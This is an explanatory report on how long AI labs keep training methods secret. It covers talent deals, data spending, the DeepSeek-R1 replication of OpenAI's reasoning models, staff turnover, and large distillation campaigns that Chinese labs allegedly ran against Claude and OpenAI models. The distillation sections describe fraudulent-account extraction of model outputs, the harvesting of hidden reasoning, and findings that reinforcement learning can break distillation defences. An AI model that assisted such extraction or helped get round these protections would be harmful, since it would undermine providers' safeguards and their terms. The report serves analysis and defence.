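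Google made a similar purchase in 2026. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google discussed paying over $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and obtain a non-exclusive licence. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Google completed the deal by September. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder who had helped estimate how fast training methods improve, had joined Google DeepMind in August. At $1.5 billion, Google would have paid about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 or so employees. Because a non-exclusive licence lets Mechanize license the same work to others, Google seems to have valued the people and their knowledge more than exclusive rights to the tasks.

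Suppliers are also buying one another. In July 2026, Mercor acquired Deeptune, which makes training environments for AI agents (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Such acquisitions leave labs with fewer independent suppliers, but they don't shut any lab out as long as the new owner sells to everyone.

### Text from a lab's own models

Any lab with a good model can generate training text, which mainly takes compute. One method is to have the model reword existing documents. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists this among the techniques that the developers of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 have published, and says that training on reworded text worked better than repeating the original. Labs also save a model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and use them to train its successors, as Meta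 did for a recent coding model.

A rival can use the same techniques to generate training text, but its model's text may be worse. The leader's model solves harder problems, so it produces better step-by-step solutions for training the next model. A rival can narrow that gap by training on the leader's answers, if it can get them. Generated text therefore helps the leader most when it comes from a model that the public cannot use.

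### Is data a matter of money or of insight?

Peter McCluskey replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024 that the data wall was mainly a question of cost. He argued that labs had used up the easiest sources, but that plenty of useful data probably remained for those willing to pay. He expected labs to differ modestly in how quickly they spent the money. If a large gap opened between labs, he thought the more likely cause would be the techniques Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling".

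Spending figures so far support his view, since a company that can afford frontier-scale compute can also afford the data. The $1 billion Anthropic discussed spending is about a twentieth of the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

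Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data account for most algorithmic progress. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Llama 2, which has a practically identical design and training setup. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed much more closely at the skills that people test. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

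In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han, a student, combined model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, so the newest recipe and dataset together cut compute by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 that comes from multiplying the two. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text probably matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

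All the datasets in this experiment were public, so any lab could have downloaded them and got the whole 12-fold gain. Data can be the main source of progress without setting labs apart. Much of the gain came from learning how to choose text. The 2019 dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 dataset was chosen using a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Greenblatt would call that an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can find it by running experiments on chips, without private data. An unpublished filter would therefore be a secret method, even if all the text came from the public web.

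Greenblatt described two thought experiments in an August 2026 interview with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. In the first, a lab trains a model today with only GPT-3's compute, about 3 × 10²³ operations. He thinks it would be moderately better than GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the earlier estimate. Better methods and data would then have cut the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level by a factor of nearly 70 in a little over three years, or somewhat more than threefold a year. This rate agrees with the usual estimates, but it combines the gains from methods with those from data.

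The second experiment is meant to separate the effect of better methods from that of expert data. A current model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, builds two systems for the later stages of training, both with access to the internet. One uses today's best methods and hardly any human experts, while the other uses 2024 methods and a great many experts. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mostly because labs have learned which ones to build and have models do much of the building. He also thinks losing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference.

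MBI Deep Dives describes the idea as holding compute or data constant, but the second experiment changes only the amount of expert work and keeps the rest of the data the same. Nobody has run it, and Greenblatt himself says it is unclear whether Mythos 5 could produce a model better than itself this way. Mythos 5 has also presumably learned from years of expert data already, so the system with hardly any experts would still benefit from that earlier work. A good result would therefore show only that a lab can stop buying expert data once it has a strong model, and a new competitor might still have to buy a great deal.

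Patel doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at programming without human experts. His reply to the point about spending is that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it. So an input can be essential even if little is spent on it, but that doesn't mean it separates competitors, since any company can buy oil.

If Greenblatt is right about environments, McCluskey's argument applies to the tasks but not to the knowledge of which tasks to make. A lab can order 10,000 tasks from Mercor, but it must first decide what they should teach, and the labs that know this best have reason to keep it secret. McCluskey's argument is also weaker for data that take a long time to gather. Money can pay for many biological experiments at once, but it can't make a week-long experiment finish in a day, and each round may depend on the results of the one before. A lab that started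 a year earlier could therefore keep much of its lead over a richer rival.

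## How long does a secret training method stay secret?

Knowing which tasks to train on is an advantage only until rivals know it too, as with any other method. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's reasoning models, the first rivals caught up two to four months after release. OpenAI had probably been working on the method for most of a year before that. Other methods may stay secret longer because no product reveals them.

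### What makes a method hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND report draws on a workshop with 20 experts, list several properties that decide how easily a method leaks. Size matters because one person can memorise a tuning trick that may take only a few sentences to explain, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access matters too, because each extra engineer who needs a method for their job is another person who can pass it on. Where the method is recorded also matters. The same recipe often exists in code, a design document, slides for the company's leadership and researchers' memories, so securing the code alone doesn't protect it.

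Outsiders can also infer some methods from the product, as with reasoning models. Every secret method eventually stops giving an advantage, either because somebody else discovers it or because something better replaces it. RAND estimates that this takes anywhere from weeks to years. Good security can delay a leak, but it can't stop a rival from having the same idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism is central to the Transformer, yet it is so compact that people at the workshop said an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

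### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a chain of thought before answering. It included graphs in which the model's accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think, along with several full examples of its reasoning. Customers saw only summaries, and OpenAI named "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the training data, the algorithm or how it scored the model's attempts.

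Outsiders could immediately connect o1 to earlier published work. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick from a paper of May 2022. In OpenAI's online talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), posted three weeks after the release, three of the researchers behind o1 discussed how it breaks problems into steps and corrects its errors.

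But many outsiders guessed wrong about the details. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), which began within weeks of the model's release, built trees of possible reasoning steps and used a second model to score each step. This was a natural guess because OpenAI had published a large set of step-by-step scores. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) still treated search as one of four key components of any reproduction.

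DeepSeek found something simpler. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3, the company's pretrained model, and gave it problems in maths, programming and logic with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model made 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct final answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

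advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual algorithm needs another model, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an attempt should do. DeepSeek's algorithm uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek published it in early 2024, months before o1 came out.

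After 10,400 training steps, the model, called R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American school students. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches without training on human examples of either. It also mixed English and Chinese within answers. To make the finished model, R1, easier to read, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples, a second round of reinforcement learning and about 800,000 more training samples.

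| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1258 | 1673 | 1444 | 2029 |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. The o1 column shows a version from September 2024, which OpenAI improved before the full release in December. R1 was still clearly comparable to o1. DeepSeek released R1's weights and training recipe 130 days after o1-preview came out.

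### Who else found it, and how fast

DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before the 130 days were up. It put a preview online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba released a preview of its own model, QwQ, about a week later, and Google followed with an experimental reasoning model in December. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 came out in the same week as DeepSeek's and reported an AIME score of 77.5%, also without tree search or step-by-step scoring. None of the other three companies could have used DeepSeek's published recipe. Some of the four may have had help from gossip or new recruits, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on its models' answers. But four companies in two countries reached working versions within about four months, which is hard to explain unless any strong lab that looked for the idea could have found it.

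Once the recipe was public, it spread much faster. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists half a dozen reproductions by April 2025, including a low-cost one from Berkeley, one from a Hong Kong university and a tutorial in Chinese. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes another that got the same self-checking behaviour from a model with only 7 billion weights. These groups reproduced the effect, which is much easier than matching R1. One project announced that it had beaten o1-preview on AIME with 43.1%, but OpenAI had reported a slightly higher score of 44.6% for o1-preview.

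The published recipe also left out many details that others needed to match DeepSeek's results, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the reproductions. DeepSeek later released a longer version of the paper with many more settings. Such details can matter a lot. The model's scores jumped when DeepSeek changed one of the newly published settings late in training, doubling the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200.

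OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can be sure that R1 was trained the same way. The secret may still be intact, but it stopped being worth much once rivals had a method that worked about as well. The same could happen to other secret methods even if no employee ever leaks them.

### Why it helps to know that something works

A lab that does not know whether an idea will work has to decide how long to keep funding it. The graphs in OpenAI's announcement suggested that reinforcement learning on chains of thought kept improving results as a lab spent more on it, so a rival whose first attempts failed had reason to suspect its own execution rather than the idea, and to keep trying.

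The announcement also narrowed the search. Suppose that a lab has n candidate ideas, that just one of them works, and that testing each takes a month. On average it finds the right one after

(n + 1) / 2 months

If each candidate method takes a month to test, finding the right one among ten takes five and a half months on average. If a rival's product rules out all but three, it takes two months. These numbers are invented, but the saving is large whenever a product reveals the general direction. Published failures also narrow the search. DeepSeek's original paper described the lab's failed attempts to use tree search and step-by-step scoring, the two techniques other groups were still pursuing, which spared those groups further months of work.

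A subtler method, such as a better way to filter web text, is harder for rivals to identify. It makes the lab's next model somewhat better at everything, so competitors can't tell whether the improvement came from the data, the network design or the number of chips.

### Counting from the discovery instead of the release

The four months run from the day OpenAI showed the model to the public, but OpenAI had the idea earlier. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which had shown promise at maths. In July 2024, it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry. Strawberry became o1. If the work of November 2023 was an early form of the same method, OpenAI had it for about ten months before releasing o1 and 14 months before DeepSeek published a recipe. OpenAI could not sell the product in those ten months, but it could use the method to build better models.

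GPT-3's history shows the same difference. In May 2020, OpenAI described the model's design, size and mix of training text, but kept the weights private. Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced language models with about 200 billion weights in April and May 2021. DeepMind announced Gopher, with 280 billion weights, in December 2021, but its documentation dates the model to December 2020. So DeepMind was about seven months behind OpenAI, though the announcements suggested 19. Meta did not offer researchers a close copy of GPT-3 until May 2022.

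Secrecy explains little of that delay, because most of the method was public. In a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities on how GPT-3-like models spread, Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by engineering expertise. Rivals took longer to copy this mostly published method than to match a secret one later. By 2024 many more companies had the chips, the staff and a strong base model to start from, and any company with those can use a new idea quickly.

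In a more recent case, another lab also matched the result in about four months. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but neither published its full method. In late November DeepSeek released the weights of a model that reached the same standard on the same problems, and described how it was trained.

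### Have any methods stayed private for longer?

Some methods probably do stay secret for a long time, but they are hard to identify because a lab that is still keeping a secret does not announce it. One candidate is Google's handling of very long inputs. In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens at once, and said little about how. OpenAI first offered a model with the same limit 14 months later, and Anthropic did so after 18 months. The delay may have had more to do with the cost of serving such long inputs than with a missing technique. Researchers at Berkeley published a method for inputs of that length in February 2024, and Anthropic said the next month that its Claude 3 models could already accept more than a million tokens.

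Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives an example from physics of a secret that held. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for controlling a nuclear chain reaction, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, got the measurement wrong. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls the mistake that doomed it. Historians dispute how much the error mattered, since another German physicist soon suspected that impure graphite was to blame. Still, the secret was of the most durable kind, because it was a single number that led to no visible product for years and few people outside the project could have measured it. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a lab's record of which experiments failed.

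### Papers and technical reports

The leading American labs publish little about how they train their best models, while several Chinese labs publish a good deal. DeepSeek's paper lists who proposed the algorithm, who refined it, and who led the work on maths and on code, which makes the paper useful to a competitor's recruiters as well as its engineers.

Publication of this kind helps everyone except the publisher catch up, but not equally. Google can add the methods in DeepSeek's papers to its own secret ones, while DeepSeek can read much less about Google's methods. If followers publish and leaders don't, the leaders have all the public methods plus some private ones, and the followers mostly close the gaps between one another. Publishing a follower's discovery still limits how far ahead a leader can get, because a method the leader had kept secret becomes common knowledge.

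### Staff who change employers

People take methods with them when they change jobs, even if they take no files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. Their experts thought even the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a $1,000 budget, could feasibly obtain secrets from former employees.

According to the 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire, Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

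These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a small group can hold a secret. Aschenbrenner thought that a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough. Take 30 people who leave independently at OpenAI's average rate, which is about 18% a year. The chance that all of them are still there after t years is

0.67^(30t / 2)

The chance that nobody who knows the method has left is 14% after four months and about 0.2% after a year, by which time five or six will probably have left. At Anthropic's departure rate, it is 33% after four months. Not everyone who leaves joins a competitor, and key researchers may be more loyal than average, or better paid to stay. The DeepSeek-R1 paper marks five of its nearly 200 contributors as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors. Even so, a lab that wants to keep a method secret for two years should expect some of the people who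 know it to be working elsewhere by then.

California law does little to stop them. The state has long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, and since 2024 this has included clauses signed in other states. A company can still sue someone who takes or uses its trade secrets, but California courts won't block a new job just because the employee could hardly avoid using what they know.

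Courts in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain for six months and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. If a method like o1's stays valuable for about four months after release, a one-year clause outlasts it. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023, which would have nearly removed that protection. DeepMind's clauses do not restrain its researchers in California.

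### Talk between researchers

Secrets also spread when researchers talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to learn, at a conference, over dinner or in an online chat. They argue that it works well on AI researchers because the field values open discussion and people are often unsure which details are secret. The experts they consulted rated human sources of this kind as the most serious threat, ahead of hacking.

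It is much harder to measure how much passes between labs this way. A ten-second hint, such as "we stopped scoring the individual steps", could save a rival months. But DeepSeek's enlarged paper suggests that a rival who hears the idea still has to find the right learning rate, write problems with reliable answers and discover that the length limit needs to go up.

### Can a lab with less compute rediscover methods?

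DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took very little compute by frontier standards. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps, with 512 attempts in each). Even if every one had run to the maximum length, that would be some 210 billion tokens. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and producing a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per weight, which gives

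8 × 37 billion × 210 billion ≈ 6 × 10²²

operations. This leaves out some costs that grow with the length of the answer, but it is still only a few per cent of the 4 × 10²⁴ or so behind R1 as a whole. It also leaves out every failed experiment.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop each. All the experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though testing them could require many chips at once. A researcher limited to either eight Nvidia H100 chips or the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 could have developed about half of the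 36.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries. His evidence supports this for the methods he counted, all of which had been published and used in an open model. He excluded closed labs, whose discoveries may need far more compute. He also excluded reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining, as well as failed experiments and most of the later work to check that an idea holds up in a large model. Many ideas fail at that last step, according to Alex Paino of OpenAI. Outsiders are also most likely to make and publish discoveries that need little compute, so the published methods would mostly be of that kind even if the best secrets took a great deal of compute to find.

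The compute needed to develop a new method is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a measurable amount. If that continues, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s in 2028. DeepSeek or Moonshot could manage this, but most universities could not. Each experiment of that size would take a quarter of the compute that went into R1, so a lab couldn't run many. Followers will probably keep finding most methods of the older kind, which take less compute. They are more likely to fall behind on methods whose benefits appear only in very large models, unless they can learn from a leader's product where to look.

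### The comparison with trading firms

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that labs could keep their secrets is his comparison with quantitative trading firms. It rebuts the objection that a secret must leak if someone could explain it in an hour.

But trading firms have some advantages that AI labs lack. They don't sell their strategies to the public, whereas anyone can buy access to a lab's model and study what it does. They also commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more, an arrangement that employers in California can't enforce. Even so, their secrets aren't completely safe. In April 2024 Jane Street, the firm that Aschenbrenner gives as his example, sued a competitor and two of its own former traders over a strategy for trading Indian options.

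Trading firms and AI labs also have different incentives when they learn a rival's secret. A trading strategy earns less as more people use it, so a firm that learns one has good reason to keep quiet, but a training method works just as well when ten labs have it. When DeepSeek published R1's recipe, it gave up some advantage over other followers, but the model worked no worse, and the company gained attention and a reputation that helps it recruit. An AI method can therefore reach everyone as soon as one lab publishes it, while a leaked trading secret may stop at one competitor.

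The comparison with trading firms fits best for methods that leave no trace in the product and that only a few people need to know, such as a data filter or the settings of a large training run. Labs could probably protect these much as those firms protect their strategies, if they were willing to restrict what their own researchers tell one another. But when a lab releases a new kind of product, such as a model that visibly reasons before answering, every rival starts looking for the method that day.

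## How much do rivals copy through a model's answers?

A rival can benefit from a secret training method without learning what it is, by sending questions to the model that the method produced and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. American labs and three US agencies say that Chinese companies do it on an enormous scale. There is good evidence that the copying happens, but much less evidence of how much it has helped the companies that do it.

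### What a rival gets from the answers

Distillation usually works like pretraining, except that a student model learns to predict a teacher model's answers to questions instead of web text. After enough examples, it handles new questions more like the teacher does. Many labs distil their own models to make small, cheap versions, and they can also use the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, while an outsider generally gets only the text.

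The rival does not get the teacher's weights, so it cannot run or modify the original. It also does not learn which web pages the lab kept, how the lab scored the model's attempts, or which experiments failed. When the leader releases a better model, the rival has to collect new answers, and it cannot begin until customers can use that model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

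But rivals can start copying a new model very soon after its release. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese lab MiniMax was in the middle of a distillation campaign when a new Claude model came out, and redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Answers alone do not make up for a shortage of chips, though. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that the student model's ability also depends partly on the compute available to train it.

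A rival lab can use a stronger model to help design its training, as well as to produce examples to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against marking schemes, which provides the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Zhipu AI using Claude to write tasks and filter training data, and Alibaba using it to help develop reinforcement learning environments.

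### Why hidden reasoning is worth more

The most valuable text is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Every answer in the AIME maths competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model trained only on this number gets at most ten bits of information per problem and still has to work out how to reach it. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, including intermediate steps, checks and mistaken approaches that the model abandoned. Leading labs show customers a summary of the reasoning instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the full record can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

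OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) tests how much difference the summaries make. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with the full reasoning. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports their scores on two cybersecurity tests in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

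| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from runs that allowed the students about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. The other student may have learned to think for longer than the smaller limit allowed. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the experiment measures how much the hidden text adds, not how much distillation helps overall.

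In experiments on commercial models, *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models still recovered "nontrivial capability" from summaries of the reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that further reinforcement learning could remove much of the protection that hiding the reasoning seemed to give. Labs also can't hide some useful text, because a customer who pays a model to repair a program has to receive the repair.

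### The accusations and the replies

In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this during the peer review of its R1 paper, telling the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

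In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's response. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train rival models. That month OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such conduct and standard industry practice is blurred, since distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is itself a common and legitimate technique.

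The US government sided with the labs in a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September. The NSA, CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

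Anthropic's longer report followed two days later. It named seven labs, adding Xiaomi and SenseTime to the agencies' list and leaving out StepFun. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the report's counts.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
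| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not given | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | not given | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection. The split between companies is uncertain too, because some accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says SenseTime bought some of its transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

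China's government responded to American pressure by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Every company named in these disclosures is Chinese, so the disclosures don't help explain the gaps between American labs. American companies could copy one another in the same way, but they are easier to sue than Chinese ones. OpenAI's revised terms, in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build a competing model, whether by training it on them or by using them to grade and select it.

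### Does copying explain the followers' position?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy. They say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they do not estimate by how much. Anthropic similarly wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues more modestly that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower".

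Another Washington organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), wants stronger action against distillation but is more cautious about what caused Chinese progress. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that "convergence does not establish causation". The paper recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and notes that benchmark scores cannot separate those gains from copied ones. It also describes the providers' exchange counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic and OpenAI both support export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress can look like evidence that the controls have failed, so both companies have an interest in attributing it to copying.

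Even accurate counts of exchanges would be hard to interpret. A coding agent typically makes a new request after every step, so one long task may produce dozens of exchanges. If the average task took 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million worked examples. Labs also made requests for purposes other than collecting examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI used most of its requests to clean up text it had already harvested. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and served its replies, though they kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

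The labs that took the most answers from Anthropic's models did not have the best models, which is some evidence that copied answers are not the main source of the followers' ability. In Anthropic's February counts, MiniMax took almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model that spring. Over the summer, Alibaba took more than six times as many as Moonshot, and Moonshot again had the best Chinese model, Kimi K3. The comparison is rough because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and only on its own models. Moonshot may also have made better use of fewer answers, but in that case its own methods mattered a good deal.

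The timing is no clearer evidence that copying helps rivals catch up. Using Epoch AI's capability index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. On Epoch AI's later scores, the gap was already below 5 points in mid-2024, before the earliest campaigns that the agencies describe. It then widened during 2025, while several of those campaigns were under way. Copying may still have helped, because the gap might have widened more without it. OpenAI's reasoning models had also just sped up progress at the frontier.

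Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with other evidence. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. DeepSeek later updated its models, which may explain part of the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could not have contributed to the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The only distillation case in Anthropic's report that involves its Fable or Mythos models is Zhipu AI's, though the agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stage of K3's training.

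The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek said when publishing it that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But that doesn't show how much of V3's ability came from copying.

Independent analysts still treated the question as open after the September reports. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI and Lambert discussed it in a podcast episode, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, under the heading "Does distillation explain the gap?" Lambert's introduction stresses how uncertain both men are about where AI is heading. The public evidence best supports the view that distillation probably helps the Chinese labs, perhaps by months, but the agencies have not shown that it is the core of the labs' work.

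### Experiments that measure the gain

DeepSeek found that a model improved far more by training on a larger model's output than by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a public Alibaba model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same original model on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, which is about twenty times larger, it scored 72.6%.

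Javaheri and colleagues mostly got the opposite result. They trained small models on the same maths questions, either by distillation, which uses a teacher model's answers, or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone worked better in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone, but they had enough compute to test the combination only on models of up to 3 billion weights.

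The size of the teacher may explain the disagreement. In most of Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the teacher had 14 billion weights, so the larger students were not much weaker than the model they copied. If so, distillation helps a lab that is far behind more than one that has nearly caught up. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of Kimi K3.

Javaheri and colleagues also show why the combination works. Reinforcement learning raised the chance that a model's first attempt was right, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, which gives later reinforcement learning more successes to reward. If a student model solves a hard problem in 0.1% of its attempts and distillation raises this to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 47%, so training on the problem becomes worthwhile. The student's developer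 still needs the chips and know-how to run the reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs took. It published no scores for this. Anthropic says it also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little on those subjects.

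The closest thing to a measured result from a real campaign concerns Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, before releasing the model, Zhipu AI used another American lab's best model to solve security challenges and had Claude grade the answers. Japan's AI safety institute then found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, 日本時事新聞 reported. The gain was in the field Zhipu AI had targeted, but the result does not show how much of it was copied, because Zhipu AI had built the challenges itself and could also have used them for reinforcement learning.

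### The test that the new defences create

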